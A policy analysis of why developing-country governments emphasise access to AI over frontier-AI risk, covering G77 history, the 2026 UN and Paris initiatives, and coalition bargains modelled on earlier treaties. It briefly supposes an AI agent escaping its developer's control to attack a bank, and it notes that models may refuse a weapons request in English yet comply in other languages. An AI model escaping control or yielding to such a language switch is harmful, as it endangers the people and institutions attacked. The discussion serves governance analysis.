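Developing countries were asking for technology transfer long before anyone polled their citizens about AI. In May 1974, soon after oil exporters had shown how much power a raw material could give them, the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on a New International Economic Order, which the G77 had pressed for. The G77's members wanted technology on better terms, fairer prices for raw materials, full control over their natural resources, and the right to regulate multinational companies. Rich countries resisted most of the programme, and talks on a code of conduct for technology transfer collapsed in 1985.

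The G77 had more success in climate talks. In 1992 governments accepted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country must help protect the climate but rich countries must do more, because they caused more of the problem and have more means to solve it. Rich countries also promised money and technology. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emissions targets for industrialised countries only.

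Today's demands about AI closely resemble these older ones. South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo want to earn more from the minerals in AI hardware, as raw-material exporters did in 1974. The South Centre proposes treating training data as a sovereign resource, as the older demands treated oil and copper.

Habit could plausibly explain the emphasis on access, because a G77 diplomat who needs more than 130 governments to accept a text will save a lot of time by starting with language they have accepted before. If habit explains this emphasis, the G77 should make similar requests about technologies that do not excite the public, and its members should talk more about access when they speak as a bloc than when they speak alone. Kenya fits the second prediction, since it pressed for capacity-building on behalf of the G77 but its president later signed the appeal for control of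 frontier AI.

A large study of UN speeches gives some further support. In *What Drives the International Development Agenda?*, Baturo, Dasandi and Mikhaylov (2017) analysed countries' statements in the yearly General Debate from 1970 to 2016. They used software to group words that tend to appear together and found 16 topics, two of them mainly about development. These were economic development, with words such as "trade", "debt", "growth" and "technology", and sustainable development, with words such as "climate", "education", "health" and "women". They then tested how the share of each speech about these topics was related to the traits of the speaker's country, allowing for its region and for changes over time.

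| Country trait | Talk of economic development | Talk of sustainable development |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Little difference | High in the poorest countries, lower up to about $30,000 a head, then higher again, and low in the very richest |
| Population | Little difference | High in very small countries, many of them islands |
| Democracy | Little difference | Highest in partly democratic countries |
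| Aid received | Little difference | Slightly higher with more aid |
| Civil conflict | No difference | Lower during conflict |
| Region | Highest in South Asia, and in Latin America and the Caribbean | Highest in South Asia, and in East Asia and the Pacific |

If voters had pushed their leaders to talk about economic development, democracies should have talked about it more than autocracies, but there was little difference. Region mattered more, as it might if diplomats from neighbouring countries shared a tradition.

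However, the results also don't fit well with the theory that need drives these demands, because the poorest countries talked about economic development only a little more than other developing countries did. The software measured which subjects countries discussed, not what they asked for, so a rich country that praised free trade could score as highly as a poor one that asked for debt relief. The study also ends six years before ChatGPT and includes no measure of public opinion. It suggests that public pressure is less important in explaining why countries talk about development in general, but it doesn't show whether AI is an exception.

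### Fear of dependence

A country that gets all its AI from abroad can lose access to it. If a tax office or hospital relies on an American model, the developer could raise the price, or the US government could order the developer to cut off service. Relying on Chinese suppliers would create a similar risk. Governments that worry about sovereignty may therefore want their own models, chips and data centres, whatever their citizens think of AI.

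Export controls have made the danger of losing access less hypothetical. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries since 2022, as Tavenner (2026) explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on chip exports to most of the world, including India and Brazil. The Trump administration dropped the plan that May, but by then governments on good terms with Washington had seen that they could face controls too.

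Enforcement can affect third countries such as Malaysia. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled. If the United States responded with tighter controls on Malaysia, honest Malaysian buyers would suffer as well.

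Having data centres at home doesn't end a country's dependence on other countries. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and distinguishes where companies have their headquarters from where the work takes place. Vietnamese companies hold one position in the chain, but four kinds of activity take place in Vietnam. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one kind of activity takes place in Switzerland. Neither company headquarters nor local activity gives a government control by itself. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, run data centres in South Africa but must also obey American law.

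Liu and Turobov also find that national policies tend to mention the visible parts of AI, such as language models and large investments, and leave out the materials, chip design, packaging and networking equipment that AI needs. A country could train a model in its own language and still depend on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip.

A government that feared dependence would sometimes choose a weaker model that it could run itself, whereas one that shared its citizens' enthusiasm would want the best available AI. Brazil's plan for a national supercomputer and Portuguese-language models fits the first motive, as does India's defence of its right to develop its own AI.

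Concern for sovereignty also helps to explain why some governments are wary of safety rules. An international limit on training very capable models would restrict a country's freedom much as an export ban does, and the countries with the largest existing models would probably lose least. But this concern doesn't always make governments wary of such rules. Many European governments also worry about depending on American technology, yet several of their leaders signed the appeal for control of frontier AI.

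### Offers from China and the United States

Developing countries may also ask for access because two great powers compete to provide it. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, reports that eight more signed two weeks later. By 9 November the organization officially had 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (Cao and Sun, 2026), a report from China's state news agency.

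SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists the 37 countries that had joined WAICO by early August. SESEC is a European project that follows standards policy in China. Sixteen of the countries are in Asia (counting Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa are on the list, but India and Nigeria are not.

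The organization has three priorities: building AI capacity, matching countries that need AI with countries and companies that can supply it, and supporting the UN. Reducing risks and promoting safe AI are among its aims but not its priorities. SESEC compares the organization to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether members will shape the organization's standards or adopt Chinese ones.

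China has also made specific offers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, President Xi Jinping promised to fund 5,000 AI research projects, along with training programmes and cooperation centres. Chinese companies also release strong models that anyone can download and adapt, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. China has far less hardware to offer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much computing power in 2026 as its US rival Nvidia.

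American offers are strongest where China's are weakest. In July 2025 President Trump ordered his government to promote exports of complete AI packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. India joined the American-led Pax Silica chip alliance during its own summit. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and American companies are eager to sell them. A Chinese commentary summarised in China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* therefore oversimplifies when it contrasts an open, development-minded China with an America focused on export controls.

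When two suppliers compete, a government gains by telling both what it wants. It gains much less by talking about catastrophic risk, because China emphasizes capacity-building and the Trump administration opposes global rules. If this competition helps explain the emphasis on access, we would expect governments to ask for more when the offers improve, and to talk more about safety if a great power begins to reward it, even if public opinion stays the same.

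These offers seem to encourage the demand for access, but they probably didn't create it, because developing countries were asking for technology transfer fifty years before China founded its organization. Membership doesn't closely follow public opinion. India and Nigeria, two of the countries that best fit the claim about enthusiasm, were missing from the August list, while Brazil joined despite its worried public. India more likely stayed out because of its rivalry with China than because of its citizens' views on AI. Governments that join can still be concerned about frontier AI. Kenya and South Africa joined in July, and their presidents signed the appeal for stronger control in September.

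### Company influence

Companies can influence governments by lobbying them and choosing where to invest. A government that hopes for a data centre may avoid discussing strict rules because the company could build in another country. Chesterman warns that companies tend to look for more permissive jurisdictions, and says many companies now accept the need for regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals in practice.

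India had reason to please investors when it hosted its summit, and the declaration favoured voluntary measures led by industry. But the government already preferred such measures at home, so investors may have welcomed the policy without causing it.

Lokshin's results suggest that the fear of losing investment is partly mistaken. In his model, customers value stable regulation and enforceable rules on data, so a country with weak institutions could lose business even with very light rules.

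Company pressure is also an unlikely explanation for many of governments' demands. Compulsory technology transfer, payment for training data and the copyright payments that Brazil's Senate approved would all cost AI companies money. Companies are therefore more likely to be responsible for the absence of strict rules than for the demand for access.

There is little evidence of companies directly lobbying developing countries' governments on AI diplomacy. If companies have a strong influence, governments would probably soften their positions soon after investment pledges or private meetings with executives, regardless of public opinion. Ministers' diaries and lobbying registers, where they exist, would help test this.

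### Too few specialists

Negotiating about frontier AI takes technical knowledge. An official might have to judge whether a test can reliably show that a model won't help someone make a biological weapon. Asking for cheaper computing power requires less expertise, and the G77 already has suitable language for it. A small ministry might therefore concentrate on access even if its minister were very worried about catastrophic risk.

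Cai and Guan include technical staff in the public sector in their measure of capability, but figures for how many AI specialists foreign ministries employ are hard to find. Several African governments gave safety less prominence in speeches than in their written strategies, which experts often help to draft. That difference could reflect a shortage of specialists in government, but leaders may also know about the risks and choose to talk about jobs and growth.

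A shortage of staff doesn't always keep a country out of technical discussions. Costa Rica has only about five million people, but it proposed a detailed system for countries to share safety assessments and incident reports.

This explanation would be fairly easy to test. If a training course for diplomats had more applicants than places, the organisers could choose participants by lottery and later compare what delegations with and without a place said about frontier AI. Public opinion would be about the same in both groups on average, so it couldn't explain a difference between them.

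### Countries with worried publics or no polls

Brazil, where the public is worried about AI, is a useful test of all these explanations. So are Bangladesh, Barbados and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which the large surveys of 2025 did not cover.

| Explanation | Brazil | Bangladesh, Barbados and DR Congo | Does it explain the lack of attention to catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material need | Yes | Yes | Partly, because urgent needs come first |
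| Diplomatic tradition | Yes | Yes | Partly, because the older texts are about development |
| Fear of dependence | Yes | Clearest for DR Congo, which objected to being a mere user of foreign technology | Only a reluctance to accept binding limits |
| Great-power offers | Partly, since it joined China's organization | Weakly, since none was on the August list of members | Partly, because neither power rewards such talk |
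| Company influence | Mixed, since its Senate approved costly rules | No good evidence | Possibly |
| Few specialists | Unlikely, since it has a large diplomatic service | Plausible | Yes |

Material need and diplomatic tradition are the explanations that apply to the most countries, including Brazil, where the public is worried about AI. Bangladeshis may well be hopeful about AI, but need and tradition gave their government enough reason to ask for technology even if the public is frightened of AI or unaware of it. Need probably matters more than tradition, because countries would be unlikely to keep asking for technology for fifty years if they no longer lacked it.

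Fear of dependence adds most to the explanation in countries large enough to build some AI of their own, such as Brazil and India. It explains why they want control as well as cheap services. The shortage of specialists is the most direct explanation for the lack of attention to catastrophic risk, but the evidence for it is among the weakest.

Need and tradition explain developing countries' shared emphasis on access much better than they explain the differences between those countries. Kenya and Nigeria both lack computing power and both belong to the G77, yet their leaders took very different positions on frontier AI. Public opinion, which is similar in the two countries, doesn't explain the difference either. The views of individual leaders and their advisers might explain it, and those views could change under a new president much faster than a country can build data centres.

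## Have Global South governments backed limits on frontier AI?

In the autumn of 2026, governments and the UN tried four times to tighten control of frontier AI. National leaders published an appeal in September, and the Security Council discussed the subject two days later. In November, a smaller group signed a declaration in Paris, and Barbados and the UN co-hosted a summit on AI safety. At least one G77 member took part each time, but whether these governments backed "limits" depends on how the term is defined.

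A requirement to test models before release is a mild limit. A ban on certain uses, such as designing biological weapons, is stricter, and a cap on how capable models may become or how quickly developers may improve them is stricter still. Most of the autumn's proposals were mild, and rich countries asked for little more than poor ones did.

### The Call for Control

The Finnish and Norwegian appeal, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, asks companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

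None of this would stop a company from building a more capable model. States would meet when a model crossed a threshold, but the signatories didn't say what those states could then decide. The signatories also wanted mandatory testing but asked companies for it, although only governments can force a reluctant company to test.

At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The table sorts them by region.

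| Region | Leaders | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 13 | Denmark, Estonia, Finland (two leaders), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain, plus the European Commission |
| Africa | 2 | Kenya and South Africa |
| The Gulf | 2 | Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates |
| Rest of Asia | 2 | Kazakhstan and Singapore |
| North America and Australia | 2 | Canada and Australia |
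| Türkiye | 1 | Türkiye |
| Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific islands | 0 | None |

Five of the 20 countries belong to the G77. Of these, Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are rich, and only Kenya and South Africa lack money for AI.

Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria did not sign the appeal. Neither did Britain or France, though both argued for stronger oversight in the Security Council two days later. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence that a government opposed the appeal. The government may have had too little notice or preferred its own initiative, as France probably did.

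Developing countries could also benefit from the text. Besides the promise not to widen the gap in access, the version published by the President of the Republic of Finland includes a request that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". A Kenyan regulator could cite this request when seeking help to test a foreign model. It would be less useful to a Kenyan company that wanted cheap computing power, and the signatories promised no money for either purpose.

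The list has grown since. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission a day after the launch. By 20 November, 32 countries had signed, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, quoted in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Gill did not name the newcomers, but even if all twelve belonged to the G77, only 17 of the bloc's more than 130 members would have signed.

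### The Security Council briefing

G77 members held seven of the Security Council's ten elected seats in 2026: Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, so these seven could block one by abstaining together. The 23 September briefing involved no vote, but it showed how some of them might respond to proposed limits.

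Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, gave the most detailed answer. According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he said the foremost priority was to keep human judgement and control at every stage of AI's design and development. He also said humans must be able to limit the speed and nature of AI's future capabilities. That went further than the Call for Control, whose signatories had asked for testing and oversight but not slower development.

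He then set the condition that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He argued that if a few countries set the pace and used restrictions to hold others back, existing divides would grow and a safety agenda could become a strategy of "technological exclusion". Since everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, he said, decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". He wanted governments to make these decisions in UN forums open to every country.

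Whether pacing would amount to gatekeeping depends on how it works. Suppose governments agreed that nobody could train a model above a certain capability level. The limit would first affect American and Chinese companies, and a Pakistani developer far below it could keep catching up. But if governments enforced the agreement by restricting chip sales to countries they didn't trust, the same developer might never get near the limit. Dar's objection applies to this kind of enforcement much more than to the limit itself.

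Pakistan has other reasons to raise the issue. It helped found China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dar praised in the same speech. He also spoke at length about military AI and the danger of an arms race, which matters to a country with a nuclear-armed rival next door. His support for human control may therefore come as much from fear of an accidental war as from fear of runaway AI.

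Liberia is one of the world's poorest countries, and its ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, was more willing to let the Security Council deal with the problem. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he warned against waiting for a total collapse before building collective defences. He said any technology that affects war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council". He opposed both too much and too little regulation, especially where AI is linked to cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

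The Congolese foreign minister's objection to being a mere user of foreign technology was closer to Pakistan's position. The Latin American members' positions are harder to judge because reporting on the meeting focused on company executives and the great powers. Xinhua's Chinese-language report, for example, describes only the positions of the five permanent members.

The United States and China offered these countries very different choices. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused major powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He wanted AI to remain "a shared asset for all humanity" and companies to accept public regulation and oversight. A government worried about both access and safety could find more to agree with in Fu's speech.

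But Fu also called for more open-source cooperation, which can spread dangerous capabilities as well as useful tools. China's support for governance doesn't necessarily mean it would support a cap on its own models. Russia's representative agreed that humans must control AI, but said each state should choose its own controls. That would leave a country such as Liberia with no say over models built elsewhere.

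Some of the invited speakers described risk in ways that developing countries might find easier to accept. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio named the concentration of power as one of three major threats, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including the gap between a few countries and the rest of the world. On these views, unequal access is itself a safety problem. Delangue's remedy was wider use of open-source AI, while Bengio wanted international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

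Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A developing country would lose almost nothing under such a ban, since its hospitals and schools could keep using the same models. The ban would not address the loss of human control, which Amodei named as the other major risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a point similar to Dar's about who should decide, saying in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

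### The Paris Call

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. Ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, also signed, as did four organisations from outside government and industry. Bahrain, a rich Gulf monarchy, is the only one of the six countries in the G77. Kenya and South Africa had joined the Call for Control with all of these countries except France, but neither was among the declaration's first signatories.

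The Paris Call addresses catastrophic risk more directly than most texts that developing countries have endorsed. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), its signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with special attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They also supported independent evaluation and strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

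Some of the commitments could help countries that didn't sign. The signatories agreed to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format. They also planned a public collection of testing tools, which could include methods for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A regulator in Dhaka could use this material for free. But the most worrying results about weapons would probably be withheld as sensitive, and the regulator would still need trained staff to interpret the rest.

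Gill counted 17 countries backing the Paris Call by 20 November. Three days later, French President Emmanuel Macron put the number at 18 heads of state and government, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Neither total shows how many of the newcomers were developing countries.

Macron also argued that accepting the Call's principles should be a condition for access to markets. This could pressure AI companies to follow a voluntary declaration, because few would want to lose customers in Europe. It could also produce the gatekeeping that Dar described. A start-up in Nairobi might have to prove that it met standards its government had no part in writing, and it would find the paperwork much harder to afford than OpenAI would.

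### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, co-hosted the Special Summit on AI Safety in its capital, Bridgetown, on 23 November 2026. This put the word "safety" back in a summit title nine months after governments left it out of the New Delhi Declaration. About 150 people were due to attend in person or online, including ministers from Finland and Norway, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The agenda excluded military AI, and one roundtable was about access, inclusion and linguistic diversity.

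Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies pay for shared regional pools of GPUs. One pool might serve many Caribbean islands, letting a university book time on it instead of buying its own chips.

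These two requests fit together well. The pools would provide enough computing power to test models or adapt them to local needs, but far too little to train a frontier model. Rich countries could fund the pools without creating new frontier developers, and strict limits on the most capable models would not affect most of the pools' users.

The summit's formal product was the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Despite the title, Xinhua's summary of it is about getting governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. The organisers had planned no negotiated outcome, so the Call to Action is an appeal from the summit, not an agreement between states. The countries represented there took on no obligation to fund the pools or control frontier models.

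Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that the Finnish minister, Lulu Ranne, thought the summit had heeded the Call for Control, her government's own appeal. Her ministry also took from the summit the message that countries should share AI's benefits more evenly. Two governments with very different needs were both satisfied, which suggests real common ground, but this was easier to achieve because they did not have to agree on a text.

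In a public conversation with António Guterres, Mottley went further than the Call to Action. An interviewer asked whether a developer whose AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank should compensate the bank, and whether the government needed a "kill switch" to block that developer's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, adding that the kill switch "has to be a condition of the sale."

Under that condition, a small country could get access to AI and keep some control over it. Mottley wanted the buyer to be able to end the service, whereas governments that depend on foreign technology usually fear that the supplier will cut them off. But cutting off a model in Barbados would not stop an agent on servers abroad from attacking the island's banks. It would also disrupt hospitals and ministries if they had come to rely on the same model. Liability could do more to prevent attacks, because a company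 that expected to pay for the damage would have a reason to test its agents first.

### Guterres's framework

At the end of the summit, Guterres called on UN members to develop a multilateral AI risk management framework with independent oversight within a year. He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, and he wanted every country to have support in putting these into practice. He said the development of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety".

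The proposed framework is much milder than this wording, which, taken literally, would require developers to slow down whenever safety fell behind. Gill said countries could use the framework to build their own safety infrastructure, and that it was neither a treaty nor regulation. Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December, so his successor would have to persuade governments to finish the framework.

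Low-income countries clearly need support. Citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to cybersecurity incidents and low-income countries have six. That is about six teams for each of the roughly 85 high-income countries, and one for every four of the roughly 25 low-income countries. A government without a team might not notice that an AI agent had entered its systems, let alone report it to other countries.

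Guterres's proposed fund for AI capacity-building could pay for some of this work. Capacity-building here means being able to detect and respond to danger, and a government could ask for that without believing that AI is mainly an opportunity. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the Global Dialogue in July had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. The question of whether to back or oppose limits on frontier models is therefore quite new to many of them.

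### Kenya, India and the safety institutes

Some developing countries were already involved in technical work on AI safety. In November 2024 Kenya, eight other countries and the European Union became the founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Kenya was the only African member, and Kenya and Singapore were the only members from the G77.

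Kenya had no fully fledged safety institute when it joined the network, so government officials represented it. It later took part in a joint exercise in which members tested language models in ten languages, including Swahili. The network has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which also leaves out the word "safety". The signatories of the Paris Call want the network to help make test results comparable and accessible to countries in different regions. Kenya is therefore involved in work that the Paris Call promotes, although its leader was not among the first to sign.

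India was not a founding member of the network. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a national safety institute in January 2025, with a hub that would work with universities and other research bodies. The government programme that houses the institute has funded research on problems such as deepfakes and biased algorithms. India has many more engineers than Kenya and could probably do more testing for loss of control if its government prioritised this.

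Work on languages can serve both purposes. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported just before the Bridgetown summit that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A Swahili speaker may get bad medical advice. But if a model refuses to help with a weapon in English and complies in another language, anyone with a translation tool could exploit the weakness. Kenyan testers could find such failures more easily than most American or British testers could.

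### Do access and risk framings exclude each other?

In the autumn of 2026, some governments sought a share in AI while also accepting limits on it. Kenya and South Africa belong to China's organization, and their presidents also signed the Call for Control. Pakistan accepted the idea of slowing frontier AI while asking for a share in it. Barbados asked for computing power and for a way to switch models off.

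Some governments treat caution as a threat to progress. Nigeria's speech about "paranoia" and Argentina's promise not to regulate pre-emptively are examples, and the United States took a similar position in the Council. But a government can want access to AI without taking this view, because countries can spread today's models more widely while companies build the next ones more slowly. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Bridgetown summit that AI was in some ways moving faster than safety, but that its spread needed to speed up, especially in the Global South.

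Access and safety conflict when a limit takes away something a country already has or soon expects. Tighter chip controls or a ban on releasing highly capable open models that local companies rely on would do this. A long delay to a better diagnostic model would also be a loss, even for a country that could never build one. None of the four efforts required governments to accept such a loss, so they could fairly easily support both.

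A few Global South governments have backed testing, independent evaluation and human control of frontier AI, and Pakistan has accepted limits on the speed of AI development if all countries have a say. No developing country is known to have accepted a binding limit that would reduce its own access, but the rich countries that signed in September and November didn't either.

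## What terms could bring them into a safety coalition?

A coalition to limit frontier AI might not need the Global South. Dennis, Manning and colleagues wrote in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) that frontier developers were mainly in the United States and China, though companies in Canada, France and the United Arab Emirates were trying to catch up. A deal between the United States and China would cover about four-fifths of the world's AI computing power. The model treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is therefore meant for "major governments around the world".

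Other signatories can't replace these two. If a hundred developing countries agreed to cap the capability of AI models and the United States didn't, American companies could still exceed the cap. A long list of members might even hide this. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a paper from Oxford, warns that broad cooperation must not weaken the accountability of leading developers and their governments.

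Other countries matter more when limits have to be enforced for years. Shipowners can choose where to register their vessels, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now register more than 40% of the world's tonnage. An AI company that disliked the rules could similarly train its next model in a country outside the coalition. Today it would need an enormous data centre, so only a few developing countries are plausible hosts, such as the Gulf states, Malaysia, India and Brazil. But computing keeps getting more efficient, so the list will probably grow.

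Another reason to include these governments is that they could report AI incidents. An AI agent that escapes its developer's control could run on rented servers anywhere, and its first victim might be a bank in Nairobi. The more countries that can spot and report such an attack, the sooner others can respond.

Minerals give governments less leverage over AI than speeches at the UN suggest. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and in 2025 it suspended exports for months to raise the price. But most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and phones, and AI companies could outbid other buyers for the little they need. The Congolese government can use cobalt to bargain for money or factories, but it could hardly stop anyone from training a model by withholding it.

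The G77 has enough votes in the General Assembly to create or block a UN institution, so its support matters if the coalition wants one. G77 participation also affects the coalition's legitimacy, though this is harder to measure. Dennis and colleagues argue that proposals drafted without the intended beneficiaries may not match what those beneficiaries want and may win little support from other states. A government that had no part in writing a rule also has less reason to spend scarce money enforcing it.

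A coalition needs the United States and China to limit frontier AI, and perhaps a dozen other countries to stop companies from moving to avoid those limits. From most of the G77 it needs only incident reports and political support, which are easy to give. The coalition should therefore offer Malaysia and Barbados different terms.

### When is it worth joining?

A simple model shows what the terms have to achieve. A government has reason to join if:

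**harm it expects to avoid + what the coalition gives it > value of the access it gives up**

Suppose an AI disaster would cost a country $200 billion. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Its government thinks that joining a safety coalition would lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point over ten years, so it expects to avoid $2 billion in harm. The coalition's rules would also delay the arrival of better models in the country's hospitals and companies, which would cost it $4 billion. The government will join only if it also receives something worth more than the $2 billion difference.

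Suppose the public is very hopeful about AI, and the government counts every dollar of lost access as $1.50 because voters would resent the delay. The loss counts as $6 billion, and the price of joining doubles. If the government also doubts the danger and thinks joining would lower the chance of disaster by only a quarter of a percentage point, the harm it expects to avoid falls to $0.5 billion.

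| Invented case | Harm avoided | Access given up | The coalition must give more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2bn | $4bn | $2bn |
| Hopeful public | $2bn | $6bn | $4bn |
| Low perceived risk | $0.5bn | $4bn | $3.5bn |
| Both | $0.5bn | $6bn | $5.5bn |

There is little evidence that governments weigh public opinion on AI in this way, but a minister's own enthusiasm would have the same effect.

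Public enthusiasm for AI also makes AI a better form of payment. If a government counts a dollar of lost access to AI as a $1.50 loss, it should also value a dollar of donated computing power at $1.50. Offering about $2.7 billion of computing power would then be as effective as offering $4 billion in cash.

The coalition can also choose rules that cost its members less. If it only required companies to test models before release, and testing delayed release by a few weeks, the lost access might be worth $0.3 billion. Even the government that doubts the danger would then gain by joining, without any compensation.

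The model probably overstates how much a small country gains by joining the coalition. An agreement between the United States and China would make that country safer whether or not it signed, so the harm it avoids by joining may be close to zero. Dennis and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which every state benefits from common standards but each may prefer to ignore them. The coalition therefore has to offer something that only members get.

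### Three earlier bargains

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, the members promise the "fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

Developing countries did receive help with cancer treatment, farming and research, mostly through the International Atomic Energy Agency. But only about 30 countries run nuclear power plants, partly because reactors are expensive. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Exporting countries responded by forming a group to restrict sales. Many developing members of the treaty thought these restrictions broke the promise of exchange. In 2008 the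 group exempted India from its main restriction, so India gained, without joining the treaty, the access that members had accepted limits to get.

The nuclear powers still have about 12,000 warheads. Dennis and colleagues cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a case where restrictions improved security but also created lasting inequalities, which have become more contentious. Yet nearly every country has joined the treaty and stayed in it. Most of them probably cared more about keeping the bomb from their neighbours than about getting nuclear technology, which suggests that a bargain can survive disappointing benefits if its members take the danger seriously.

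The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. It gave developing countries that used only small amounts ten extra years to comply. China and India still stayed out, because they expected to make many millions of refrigerators and saw no reason to pay for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused.

In 1990 governments in the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million and promised $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, and a contested decision needs a majority of each group. The treaty's members also agreed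 not to trade the chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out expensive.

The money arrived, and the fund has approved more than $4 billion of spending. Developing countries had ended almost all their use of CFCs by 2010. Technology transfer went less well, because foreign firms asked some Indian companies for very high prices for licences to make the substitutes. Enforcement eventually worked. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen. They later traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities cracked down.

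This is the most encouraging precedent, but the chemicals had good substitutes, so a family with a CFC-free refrigerator gave up nothing. The nearest AI equivalent is an older or better-tested model, which may be almost as useful for teaching mathematics but could be much worse at finding a new drug. Air samples can also reveal a banned gas, but not a secret training run.

**Vaccines.** The most recent of these bargains is the Pandemic Agreement, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in May 2025, leaving the benefit-sharing rules for an annex (WHO, 2025). Countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would aim to provide WHO with 20% of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation and the rest at affordable prices (Lowy Institute, *World Health Assembly adopts historic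 pandemic agreement*). Developing countries had pressed for a fixed share (*Governing Pandemics Snapshot*, 2025). They did less well on technology transfer, the last point in dispute, where the final wording leaves governments a lot of discretion.

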